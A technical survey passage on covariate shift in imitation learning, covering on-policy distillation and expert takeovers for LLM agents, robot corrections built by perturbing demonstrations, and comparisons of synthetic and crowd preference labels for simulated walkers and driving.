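*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* compares these methods with Qwen3 learners of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3-Coder expert of 30 billion. Training used up to 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with unit tests. The scores are the shares of issues solved in SWE-bench Verified, without 34 issues that could not be set up:

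| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turns mixed at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Random mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points for the two learners, or about 18 and 17 issues out of 466. It solved about 13 and 12 more issues than the variant where the expert finishes the run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of a single agent can differ by this much, but the evaluations in this comparison always chose the most probable token, which should reduce the variation. The ranking is the same for both learners, so mixing probably helps. The evidence from 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks is weaker. The 4B learner solved 17 after mixing and 16 after on-policy distillation, and the 8B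 learner solved 19 and 16.

It is less clear that better coverage of states caused the gains. Cloning used only the 684 expert runs that passed the tests, so it had no examples from the other 71% of tasks. On-policy distillation differs from mixing in who acts, and its expert scores the learner's tokens instead of writing its own. Having the learner take every turn while the expert still writes the labels would separate the effects of these two differences.

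Section 4.4 of the paper reports an attempt to measure covariate shift directly. The 4B learner ran once on each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks, and the measure was the per-token reverse KL between learner and expert in the states the learner reached. With cloning, the KL fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to about 0.126. With random mixing and the finishing variant, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, ending roughly 20% lower than with cloning. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training samples, when both mixed methods were already close to 0.10. At that stage, the learner trained on mixed turns solved 20 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation.

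The measurement uses the right states, because they come from the learner's own runs. But it measures how much the learner and expert disagree in those states, not how the states differ from those in the training data. The late rise in disagreement under cloning fits covariate shift, but overfitting from repeated training on the same 684 runs could also cause it. Repeating the measurement on fresh expert runs would help distinguish the two explanations, since overfitting should raise the disagreement there too.

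### States that are unfamiliar to the expert

Low disagreement with the expert is good only if the expert gives good advice in the learner's states. Thinking Machines gives an example in which it did not. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer was zero because they melt. The learner treated it as pure arithmetic. The expert solves this problem on its own. It gave low scores to the tokens that began the learner's misguided phrases, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

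*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how common this is. A learner with 1.7 billion parameters wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The experimenters cut 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions at eight points, from the start to about seven eighths of the way through, and an expert with 4 billion parameters wrote 16 continuations from each cut. For correct solutions, at least 93% of the continuations reached the right answer at every cut. For incorrect solutions to the 85 problems that the expert solved at least half the time from scratch, its accuracy fell from 82% at the start to 29% at the last cut.

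The expert often adopted the learner's mistake. The share of continuations that ended in the learner's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. In the incorrect solutions, 53% of tokens were at points where the expert succeeded less than a fifth of the time. Incorrect solutions supplied 61% of all training tokens, so about a third of the feedback came from such points.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, found a similar drop on five sets of competition problems. Their expert solved 61.0% from scratch, 28.9% when continuing from half of a learner's solution, and 22.4% when continuing from nine tenths. They note that they did not test the expert on equally long stretches of its own text, so length could explain part of the drop. The high accuracy on correct solutions in the other study makes length unlikely to be the main cause. The swap test in *O²PD* (2026) also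 supports this, since a learner did better when it started from more of an expert's solution, while the expert did worse when it started from more of the learner's.

A low success rate does not prove that a state is hopeless, since a mathematical argument, unlike a falling walker, can always start again. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that the states were often recoverable. They gave the expert unfinished learner solutions and trained it by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers from there:

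| Share of the learner's solution given | Original expert | Expert trained on learner solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| Half | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| Nine tenths | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the drop at the halfway point, even though it made the expert worse at solving problems from scratch. Much of the original drop therefore came from a weakness in the expert that training could fix.

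In tasks with many turns, the evidence is harder to interpret. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the expert's perplexity on the learner's text rose with each turn, meaning that the expert gave the learner's tokens a lower probability. They conclude that the expert's guidance becomes less reliable. But perplexity is also high when the expert is certain that the learner has made a mistake, and then its feedback is what the learner needs.

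Gui and colleagues found a different pattern in customer-service tasks that require tools. The average log-probability that the expert gave the learner's tokens was nearly flat over the first 13 turns. In the 267 failed tasks where they could identify the first wrong action, the log-probability dropped at that action and stayed lower, a modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Li and colleagues' rising curve could therefore partly reflect the growing share of runs that already contain a mistake. The results may also differ because the expert in Gui and colleagues' experiment did not see the learner's reasoning from earlier turns, which the chat format removes.

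Within a single turn, however, the expert gave the learner's tokens higher probabilities as the text grew longer. Agreement can thus rise because the expert's predictions follow from the learner's text, even if the text is wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports a case where this may have happened in training. The learner practised only on problems it had failed, and its KL divergence from the expert fell while its accuracy on new problems also fell. Thinking Machines call the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the expert assigns high probability to the learner's behaviour. After a mistake, though, the behaviour with high probability may just continue the mistake.

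Poor labels can also undo earlier progress. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) grouped tasks by how often the expert solved them. On tasks the expert never solved, two learners' success rates fell by 27.4 and 22.1 points between their peak and the end of training. Some decline from a peak chosen in hindsight is expected, but success on tasks the expert always solved stayed close to its peak.

### Moving the states towards the expert

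Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, put the two mismatches into one bound. Let d_L be the distribution of the learner's states at some turn, and ρ the distribution of the states where training takes place. Let ε_E(s) be the difference between the loss measured against the expert's label in state s and the loss measured against an ideal label. Replacing the learner's states with the training states changes the average ideal loss by at most 2B·TV(d_L, ρ). Here B is the largest possible ideal loss, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no states. Replacing ideal labels with the expert's adds at most the average of ε_E, so

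$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_L,\rho)+\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[\varepsilon_E(s)\big]$$

The paper's full bound sums these gaps over all turns. Suppose B is 1, the distance between learner and expert states is 0.1, and the label error averages 0.4 on the learner's states and 0.05 on the expert's. Training on the learner's states gives a bound of 0.4, while training on the expert's gives 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the distance is 0.5 instead, the bound for the expert's states rises to 1.05, and the learner's states are the better choice despite their poor labels.

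Liao and colleagues argue that training should rely more on expert states in late turns, where labels are worst. But the expert and learner state distributions also differ most in late turns. If both losses lie between 0 and B, the label error cannot exceed B, so the bound always favours the learner's states once the distance between the distributions passes one half. Support for using expert states in late turns therefore has to come from experiments.

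In Liao and colleagues' method, the program replays a recorded expert run up to some turn, and the learner writes only the next turn, which the expert scores. Early turns get most of the training, and the tenth turn has about 1% of the weight of the first. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, the method raised average mathematics scores by 0.3 to 2.7 points in four pairings of learner and expert, and left scores on search tasks unchanged. Liao and colleagues report that the gains grow with the gap between learner and expert, but the same 4B learner gained 2.7 points with an 8B expert and only 1.4 with a stronger 30B one.

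A further test supports the idea that unfamiliarity itself matters. The learner ended up worse when the replayed runs came from a model stronger than the expert, even though those runs presumably contained fewer mistakes. Part of the effect may instead be due to the stronger model's states being less relevant to the learner.

Li and colleagues reduce the expert's share of turns smoothly from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the learner writes every turn. The expert scores the tokens in the learner's turns, and the learner trains to reproduce the expert's turns. Averaged over three learners and three environments, this raised success rates by 25.5% relative to on-policy distillation. Unlike under the schedule with a floor of 60%, the expert's scores eventually cover entire learner runs, at a time when the learner makes fewer mistakes.

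Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, compared this schedule with takeovers. In their method, the current learner plays 5 or 10 turns, the expert continues for up to five, and the learner trains only on the expert's turns. New takeovers replace the old ones as the learner changes. The table shows success rates for a 1.7B learner and a 32B expert:

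| Task | Learner before | On-policy distillation | Mixed turns | Takeovers | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft | 23.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA | 30.5% | 29.6% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

Takeovers clearly won in three of the five tasks, whereas in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* random mixing did better than letting the expert finish. The difference may come from the labels, since Li and colleagues' schedule scores the learner's tokens on learner turns, while the DAgger study uses expert-written turns throughout. In both comparisons, the best method overall trained only on expert-written actions. Training on these actions should matter most for a weak learner, such as the one in ScienceWorld,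 because it almost never produces a useful action that the expert could reward.

The expert can also step in when there is a reason to, instead of at random. In *UOPD* (2026), the expert replaces the learner's action when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) has the expert review a web agent's work at fixed intervals and undo bad steps. Reviewing every three steps gave a success rate of 51.9% with 2,529 expert queries. Reviewing every step took 3,324 queries and gave a lower rate, and reviewing every seven steps gave 50.6%. The data covered more kinds of successful behaviour from round to round, but the expert had to intervene more often in the later rounds.

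Other methods leave out the doubtful states. *Less is More* (2026) stops every run early, and *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains only on the opening part of failed runs. Gui and colleagues stop a run once the sum of the expert's log-probabilities falls below a threshold. They also save good openings and restart the learner from them, so that training still covers some later turns. This matched the results of full runs in 27% of the time.

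### Improving the labels

Better labels make it unnecessary to give up learner states. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original expert with their retrained one in ordinary on-policy distillation, learners' average scores rose by 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points in three pairings. Training the expert on whole problems for the same number of updates produced weaker learners in the two pairings where they tested it. An expert's own score is therefore not enough to judge how well it will teach.

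*Recovering Reliable Supervision*, the study that cut up 300 solutions, uses the fact that experts can often point out mistakes they would otherwise follow. When asked to list errors, its expert was right about 73% to 81% of the time, even at points from which it rarely reached the correct answer. In the study's method, the expert sees the reference answer and critiques the learner's incorrect solution. The learner keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest using the critique. The expert then scores the rewrite while seeing the critique, and the learner trains on the rewrite without seeing it.

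The experimenters compared the scores of short continuations that corrected an error with those of continuations that carried it forward, both with and without the critique. The correction scored 1.47 higher per token with the critique, but only 0.24 higher without it.

They also measured how far the positions of the labelled tokens differ from the positions the learner reaches in use, on a scale from 0 to 1:

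| Where the expert gives feedback | Position mismatch | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's whole solution | 0.10 | 50.1% |
| Only the first 8,192 tokens | 0.21 | 52.6% |
| Solutions that the expert partly writes | 0.35 | 53.7% |
| Rewrites by the learner after a critique | 0.16 | 54.7% |

Feedback on the learner's whole solution had the smallest mismatch and the lowest accuracy, so covering the learner's states did not make up for poor labels. However, the mismatch counts only positions, and two texts of the same length can be in completely different states. The true differences in coverage could be larger, or could even rank the methods differently.

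A program that can check the result can also filter out bad labels. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an expert revise a learner's worst drafts of programs that test hardware designs, and kept a revision only if a simulator showed enough improvement. The trained 4B learner passed 69.2% of the tasks, 5.3 points more than the expert. Like the filters on corrections and takeovers, this check leaves fewer of the hardest states in the training data.

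## Robot corrections generated by perturbing demonstrations

For many robot tasks, no expert is available to take over wherever the learner fails. Designers can make corrections with less effort by taking a successful demonstration, moving the robot or an object out of place, and computing or replaying a path back. Their choice of disturbances determines which states the data cover, and the corrective actions depend on assumptions about how the robot and the objects move.

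### Multiplying ten human interventions

An early version took its mistakes from the learner and its recoveries from a person. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, turned ten human interventions into a thousand synthetic ones. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to place a square nut on a peg, but its estimate of the peg's position is wrong by up to 4 cm in each direction. The arm misses, and a person steers it to the right place. After ten such interventions, a program makes new ones:

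1. Put the peg in a new position and draw a new error for the robot's estimate.
2. Let the learner act until contact shows that it has missed.
3. Pick one of the human recoveries at random and adapt it to the new peg position.
4. Move the gripper in a straight line to the start of the adapted recovery, then play the recovery back without further adjustment.
5. If the task succeeds, add the recovery to the training data without the learner's mistake.

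Step 3 keeps the gripper's position and angle relative to the peg. If G_t is the gripper's pose at step t of the recovery, and O and O′ are the old and new poses of the peg, all written as matrices, the new gripper pose is

$$G'_t=O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t$$

The table shows success rates over 50 trials:

| Training data | Nut on peg | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without position errors | 22% | 6% | 2% |
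| The same plus ten human interventions | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 synthetic full demonstrations | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 synthetic interventions, only the ten recorded mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 synthetic interventions, new mistakes by the learner | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The full demonstrations go straight to the true position, so they contain no recoveries. The last two rows have the same number of corrections, but the corrections start from different mistakes. Letting the learner make new mistakes added 12 to 38 points, which is fairly direct evidence that coverage of mistakes matters. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of about 40 saved versions of the policy.

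Synthetic interventions are less effective than the same number of human ones. In two-piece assembly, 100 human interventions gave 46% success and 100 synthetic ones gave 24%. But the ten human interventions used to generate the synthetic ones took 3.6 minutes to collect, compared with 29.9 minutes for 100, and a program can keep generating more from them. With 5,000 synthetic interventions, success reached 88%.

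The method requires the objects' positions during data generation. It also assumes rigid objects and slow movements, so it would not suit the walker, which continues to fall while the program moves it to the start of a recovery.

### Corrections computed from displaced objects

*ORPA* generates its training data without human interventions or the learner's mistakes. It adds a small network to a frozen policy that plans a two-armed robot's joint movements 100 steps (two seconds) at a time. The network receives the camera images, the robot's state, the planned actions and a comment such as "too left", and adds a correction to the plan. In use, a person supplies the comment after a failed attempt. During training, a program moves or rotates an object in a successful demonstration and derives the comment from the direction of the displacement.

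The network's target is the demonstration's action minus the disturbed run's:

$$\Delta a_t^*=a_t^{\text{ref}}-a_t^{\text{perturbed}}$$

If a joint is at 0.50 radians in the demonstration and 0.46 in the disturbed run, the target is +0.04. Adding the target to the disturbed action gives the demonstration's action, so the method adds new states and comments but no new corrected actions. The target is right only if the demonstration's action still works from the disturbed state.

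The formula also compares the two runs at the same step, which mixes position errors with timing errors. If the joint turns at 0.5 radians per second and the disturbed run is 0.2 seconds late, the delay alone changes the target by 0.1 radians, more than twice the 0.04 in the example.

*ORPA* draws the displacements from predefined ranges, but the paper gives neither the ranges nor how often each displacement occurs, so the displacements cannot be compared with the policy's real errors. At least one kind of disturbance was unnecessary, since the original policy still grasped the object in the "too low" example.

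In simulation, the original policy passed a cube from one arm to the other in 90.0% of normal runs and 60.0% of disturbed ones. With corrections, success in disturbed runs rose to 92.3%, or 85.9% if the disturbances included rotations. On a task where the arms fit two parts together, it rose from 60.0% to between 80.3% and 84.7%. Part of the gain comes from the human comment, which the original policy does not get. A fixed rule that moves the gripper by a set amount after the same comments is a fairer baseline. It reached 81.0% on the cube task, so learning the corrections added about 11 points.

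The gains were much smaller on a real robot. Average scores on three tasks each rose by 0.03, from 0.83 to 0.86, 0.79 to 0.82 and 0.80 to 0.83, where 1 is full success and 0.5 is partial success. With 30 trials per task, that is less than one additional full success. The original policy ran under normal conditions in this test, so it had little room to improve. The paper also reports real-world failures that displacing objects does not reproduce, including bad timing, imperfect contact and unexpected object movement.

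### Disturbances unlike the learner's errors

*CARE* tested how much the choice of disturbances matters. It ran a policy 100 times and recorded how far the gripper or object was out of place whenever a stage of the task failed. It then fitted distributions to these offsets and drew new offsets from them. The simulator continued from each displaced position, and a planner computed a correction. The comparison method drew offsets uniformly from the same ranges. Both methods produced 50 corrections per error type and used the same training settings.

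Averaged over five tasks, the fitted offsets raised success from 44.4% to 56.6% for one policy and from 15.8% to 24.6% for another. Uniform sampling already gives every offset in the range some chance of appearing, so the gain must come from how often each offset appears rather than from support coverage. For example, if real errors fall within the middle half of the range for each of three directions and one rotation, only one uniform draw in 16, or about 3 of the 50 corrections, will resemble them.

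The fit doesn't need many runs. Average success across three tasks was 45.0% with 50 preliminary runs, 51.5% with 100 and 51.0% with 150. However, *CARE* fits each direction separately, so it loses any correlation between them. If the gripper tends to be rotated only when it is also too far left, many of the synthetic errors will rotate it without moving it left, which the policy rarely does.

The idea of fitting disturbances to the learner is older. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, added noise to an expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the expert had to correct the results. They set the noise from the difference between the learner's action and the expert's:

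$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

Here π̂ is the current learner, π_E is the expert without noise, and Σ̂ is the covariance of the noise, which the method can then scale up or down. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own states differs from its loss on the noisy expert's states by at most

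$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\pi}\,\|\,p_{E,\Sigma}\big)}$$

where the two distributions are over whole episodes. Without noise, a deterministic expert gives no probability to any episode in which the learner acts differently, so the divergence is infinite. Noise makes it finite, and fitting the noise makes it smaller.

On the walker and three other simulated bodies, fitted noise matched DAgger. Laskey and colleagues also tested it, using human demonstrations, on a real robot that cleared a path to a bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Cloning succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% when they tripled the variance of the fitted noise and 72% when they multiplied it by six. They suggest the higher level was too much for the demonstrators. Unfitted noise did poorly in simulation, but it had a standard deviation of 1 for every control. The walker's torques only range from −1 to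 1, so this is weak evidence about moderate noise, such as the standard deviation of 0.1 in *MoCapAct*.

Even fitted noise can miss mistakes that a learner makes repeatedly, as learners often do, because the noise is independent from step to step. Over 25 steps, a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 2.5, whereas random errors of the same size typically add up to about 0.5. A learner that always pushes slightly too far left will therefore drift into states that the noisy demonstrations rarely reach.

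Policies seem especially poor at recovering from their own errors. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recreated states from failed robot runs and let several policies continue from them. On one simulation platform, policies recovered from 15–20% of the states that came from their own failures, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70%. Some of this gap is due to selection, because every state came from a run in which the original policy had failed. Still, many of the states were recoverable, and disturbances that challenge one policy may not represent another's errors.

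Good policies make this harder because they produce few failures. On another platform in the same study, a policy succeeded in 98.83% of normal runs but only 48.00% of runs from disturbed states. A hundred normal preliminary runs would contain about one failure. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) gets more data from each failure by making slightly altered copies of the observed state in a simulator and running a recovery program from each. This covers states near known failures well, but it can't reveal kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

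### Computed actions that fail under the true dynamics

A computed correction can fail even if the disturbance is realistic. Training with ordinary input noise, for example, keeps the whole original action sequence as the target, including the first steps, which may be wrong for the shifted position. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, also shift the robot's recorded state, but they train the policy to match only the later part of the demonstrated sequence. The earlier actions are unconstrained, so the policy can learn its own way back. The method uses only existing demonstrations, without a simulator or an expert.

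The method made three types of policy more robust on 51 simulated tasks. But the robot never runs from the shifted state during training, so the data cannot show whether the way back is blocked or takes longer than the plan allows.

*XPACE* (2026) generates recoveries with a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would record. These predictions can contain incomplete recoveries or sudden visual jumps, so a filter keeps a recovery only if its last image is closer to the expert's than the image at the point of greatest deviation is. This removes many obvious failures, but a model that underestimates friction could still predict a convincing recovery that the real robot cannot carry out.

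*ARSTAG* filters its corrections with a physics simulator, which provides a stronger check. However, this check depends on the simulator's accuracy, and an action that works in simulation may still cause slipping or jamming on the real robot.

In *EXPERTGEN*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong dynamics reduce a policy's success. They raised the friction of a simulated drawer from 0.2 to 0.5, so that opening it required a firmer grip. A policy trained on scripted demonstrations then succeeded 31.4% of the time, a drop of 41.2 percentage points. Additional reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the success rate to 99.2%.

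Researchers have made demonstrations for assembly tasks by recording a robot pulling parts out of their sockets and reversing the recordings. The reversed recordings have the right positions but the wrong forces, because friction resists the part in both directions. Policies trained to imitate these recordings did poorly, though including random sideways movements in the data helped. Reinforcement learning raised average success to about 91%.

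### Widening scripted data with reinforcement learning

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues start with short programs that a language model wrote to pick up, push or stack objects. The programs have access to the objects' positions but do not handle failures, and they completed 9% to 66% of runs, depending on the task. For each task, the researchers use 1,000 scripted demonstrations to train a diffusion policy, which turns random noise z into a sequence of actions.

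Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to choose z from the current state, while the diffusion policy stays fixed. The only reward is for completing the task. The robot can therefore practise in states that the scripts never reached, but it can only use actions that the diffusion policy can produce.

Corrections generated by perturbing demonstrations raised success at lifting a banana from 69.8% to 99.8%, and at putting an object in a closed drawer from 0.5% to 80.7%. Using more than about 200 demonstrations made little difference, but with only 50, average success over four tasks fell to 58.2%.

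To test the effect of missing coverage, Xu and colleagues trained the banana policy on demonstrations in which the banana was always in the left half of the workspace. Over the whole workspace, the diffusion policy succeeded 39.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 76.8% after it. When the demonstrations covered both halves, the rates were 69.8% and about 100%. If the test positions were evenly spread and success in the left half was the same as with full coverage, success in the right half was about 9% before reinforcement learning and 54% after it. This fits the paper's statement that the final policy succeeded more than half the time outside the demonstrated region.

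Reinforcement learning thus recovered much, but not all, of the missing coverage. The robot can learn through practice that it needs to reach further right, but choosing a different z does not help if the fixed policy cannot produce that movement. The final banana policy also handled some disturbances during execution better than others, succeeding 99.4% of the time when the gripper opened at random but only 56.6% when random forces pushed the arm.

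The wider simulated data also helped on a real robot. Xu and colleagues trained camera-based policies on 20,000 demonstrations from either the scripts or the improved policies. With either dataset, the robot lifted a banana in 80% of trials, but it opened a drawer in only 10% of trials with the scripted data, compared with 65% with the improved data. The scripts' actions sufficed for a simple grasp and failed mainly where contact forces mattered.

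### Coverage during robot pretraining

A trained policy can also lose coverage while its average success rate improves. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure this by running a policy several times from the same starting position. If it succeeds from start c with probability q(c), the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over starts, is

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E_c\big[1-(1-q(c))^k\big]$$

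Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, which they call reliability, and they measure coverage by pass@k for a large k. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one start and 10% from another has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of about 83%. If further training changes the two probabilities to 100% and 0%, pass@1 stays at 50%, but pass@10 falls to 50%.

This measure of coverage describes where a policy can succeed, whereas a density ratio compares the states in two distributions. It matters for later training because a policy that never succeeds from a given starting point cannot generate a successful example from it. In Sun and colleagues' simulated tasks, coverage often peaked early and then declined while reliability kept improving. They collected equal numbers of runs from an earlier and a final version of the same policy and trained new policies on the successful runs. In a task that involved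 threading a needle-like part, policies trained on the earlier version's data achieved a pass@1 of 37.1% and a pass@32 of 88.6%, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for those trained on the final version's data.

They attribute the decline to overfitting, based on a nearest-neighbour ratio. This ratio divides the average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training action by the same distance for held-out expert actions. A ratio below 1 means that the policy's actions are closer to the training data than new expert actions are. The ratio fell as training continued.

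To counter this, Sun and colleagues train a generator that produces new pairs of camera observations and actions. They use versions of the generator from around when its own ratio first drops below 1, and mix equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On five simulated tasks, the added pairs prevented the late loss of coverage and maintained or improved reliability. Changing only the actions also preserved coverage but sometimes lowered reliability, probably because some changed actions no longer suited the recorded observation.

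The synthetic pairs gave clearly better results than the final version of an ordinary policy. Their advantage over an earlier version was smaller, and later reinforcement learning often gave similar results from either starting point. The generator imitates the distribution of expert data, so it mainly fills gaps between demonstrations and has no information about recoveries missing from them.

Sun and colleagues compared an earlier version of a policy with the final one on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, but they did not test the synthetic pairs there. Over 20 starting positions, the earlier version scored 10 percentage points higher on pass@1 and 20 points higher on pass@5. The pass@5 difference is only four starting positions.

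## Synthetic and human feedback on the same behaviour

Almost all of the feedback described so far came from programs, but many of the methods are meant for learners that people will supervise. Testing whether programs can stand in for people requires both to judge the same behaviour. In an earlier study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had programs and people compare the same behaviours of a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run.

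### Fifty people and an oracle

The learner moved at random for 1,000 steps, explored without a task for another 9,000, and then received ten rounds of feedback at intervals of 20,000 steps. In each human round, a program picked 200 pairs of segments on which several reward models disagreed. Fifty people watched each pair and chose the better segment, called it a tie, or said they could not tell. The majority vote became the label, and 100 of the usable pairs went into training. The synthetic labeller was an *oracle*, which always prefers the segment with the higher total true reward.

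No learner had any information about its task before the first round, so all three tasks and both labellers used the same pairs. Metcalf and colleagues fitted a reward model to each set of labels and trained a policy on it for 20,000 steps. The table shows the results, along with the averages after the tenth round, from step 190,000 to step 500,000. A score of 1 means that the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward for equally long.

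| Task | Human, first round | Oracle, first round | Human, after last round | Oracle, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels produced better policies than synthetic labels on the same pairs in all three tasks. The lead of 0.05 in running could easily be chance, and the ten training runs per task all used the same crowd's votes. The score of 1.01 also doesn't mean the policy ran well, because the reference policy had probably barely begun to run by then.

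Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. The crowd labelled many pairs as ties in this round, while the oracle labelled none. If two segments of flailing earn 10.00 and 10.01 points, the oracle marks the second as better, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between their predicted totals. If the pair is labelled a tie, the loss is lowest when the predicted totals are equal. An easy test of this explanation would be to have the oracle call a tie whenever the returns are close.

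Agreement between people and the oracle was a poor predictor of how similarly their policies performed. They gave the same label to 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet the two running policies were the closest in performance. Training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among people gave 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, worse than training on 100 random pairs. Choosing clear-cut pairs also changes which behaviour the reward model learns from, so part of the drop in performance could come from coverage.

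### Why only the first round isolates the labels

After the first round, the two reward models differ, so the policies trained on them reach different postures. The next pairs come from those postures, and training on their labels moves the policies further apart. From the second round on, a difference in performance can therefore come from the labels, the states they apply to, or both.

Up to step 190,000, human and synthetic feedback gave nearly equal average scores (respectively 0.59 and 0.60 for standing, 0.56 and 0.54 for walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 for running). The gap opened only after the last round. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once both segments look nearly right. The walking data support this, since people and the oracle agreed less in the last two rounds. But for standing, where the gap is by far the largest, they agreed slightly more towards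 the end. Across all tasks, agreement among the people also rose over the ten rounds, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Different coverage is another possible explanation. The feedback stops at step 190,000, and the policy then trains for 310,000 more steps against a fixed reward model. This resembles the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which correct early comparisons did not cover later play. If the human-labelled pairs included fewer nearly upright postures than the synthetically labelled ones, the reward model trained on them would have had to extrapolate further. Nobody compared the states in the two sets of pairs, so this is a guess.

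The scoring also favours the oracle, because the same true reward produced the oracle's labels and graded the policies. One walker trained to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground. The crowd may have preferred a livelier gait than the formula rewards, and under this scoring any such difference counts as the crowd's mistake.

### Crowd labels on fixed recordings

In offline training, feedback cannot affect which episodes are collected, so the recordings are the same whoever labels them. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in robotics to compare segments from such recordings, and derived scripted labels from the true reward. They fitted reward models to each kind of label, used these models to add rewards to the recordings, and trained policies with three offline algorithms.

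The table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. One type of reward model takes a single step at a time as input, and the other, a transformer, also takes the steps before it.

| Algorithm | Scripted, single step | Crowd, single step | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
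| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

Yuan and colleagues also tested mazes and a robot hand, which makes nine combinations of algorithm and task group for each type of reward model. Scripted labels did better in eight of the nine with single-step models, but crowd labels did better in six with transformers. This pattern would make sense if people judge a segment as a whole, for instance by marking it down for one stumble. A scripted label depends only on a sum of single-step rewards, which a single-step model can represent exactly. However, each score averages only three training runs, and many of the differences are small.

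The simulated driving tasks were scored by success rate, so the scripted labeller had no built-in advantage. Crowd labels led to success in 70% of left turns, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for training directly on the hand-written reward. That reward combined eight factors but evidently still left out something that people valued. For merging into a gap, the two kinds of labels gave almost equal success rates (80% and 81%).

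These results are consistent with coverage having caused much of the late gap in the walker study, since human labels worked well when they could not affect which states the policy learned from. But the studies differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues gave their workers examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. In one driving task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Metcalf and colleagues pooled fifty votes per pair. Both sets of human labels are therefore cleaner than a single untrained person's would be.

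### When people step in

A person who compares two segments adds no new states to the data, but a person or synthetic expert who gives a correction also produces part of the behaviour. People usually decide where their corrections begin. Human and synthetic corrections can therefore differ in coverage as early as the first round.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded when eight people took control of a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The data contain about 200,000 steps, 40,000 of them under human control. A common way to simulate people is to have them step in when the learner's action is much worse than the best one. But by this measure, the learner's actions were nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere. What set the takeovers apart was slow progress beforehand:

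$$\text{progress}=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

V* is the value of a state under a well-trained reference policy, and k is a number of steps. A simulated person based on this finding takes over with one probability if progress is below a threshold and with another otherwise.

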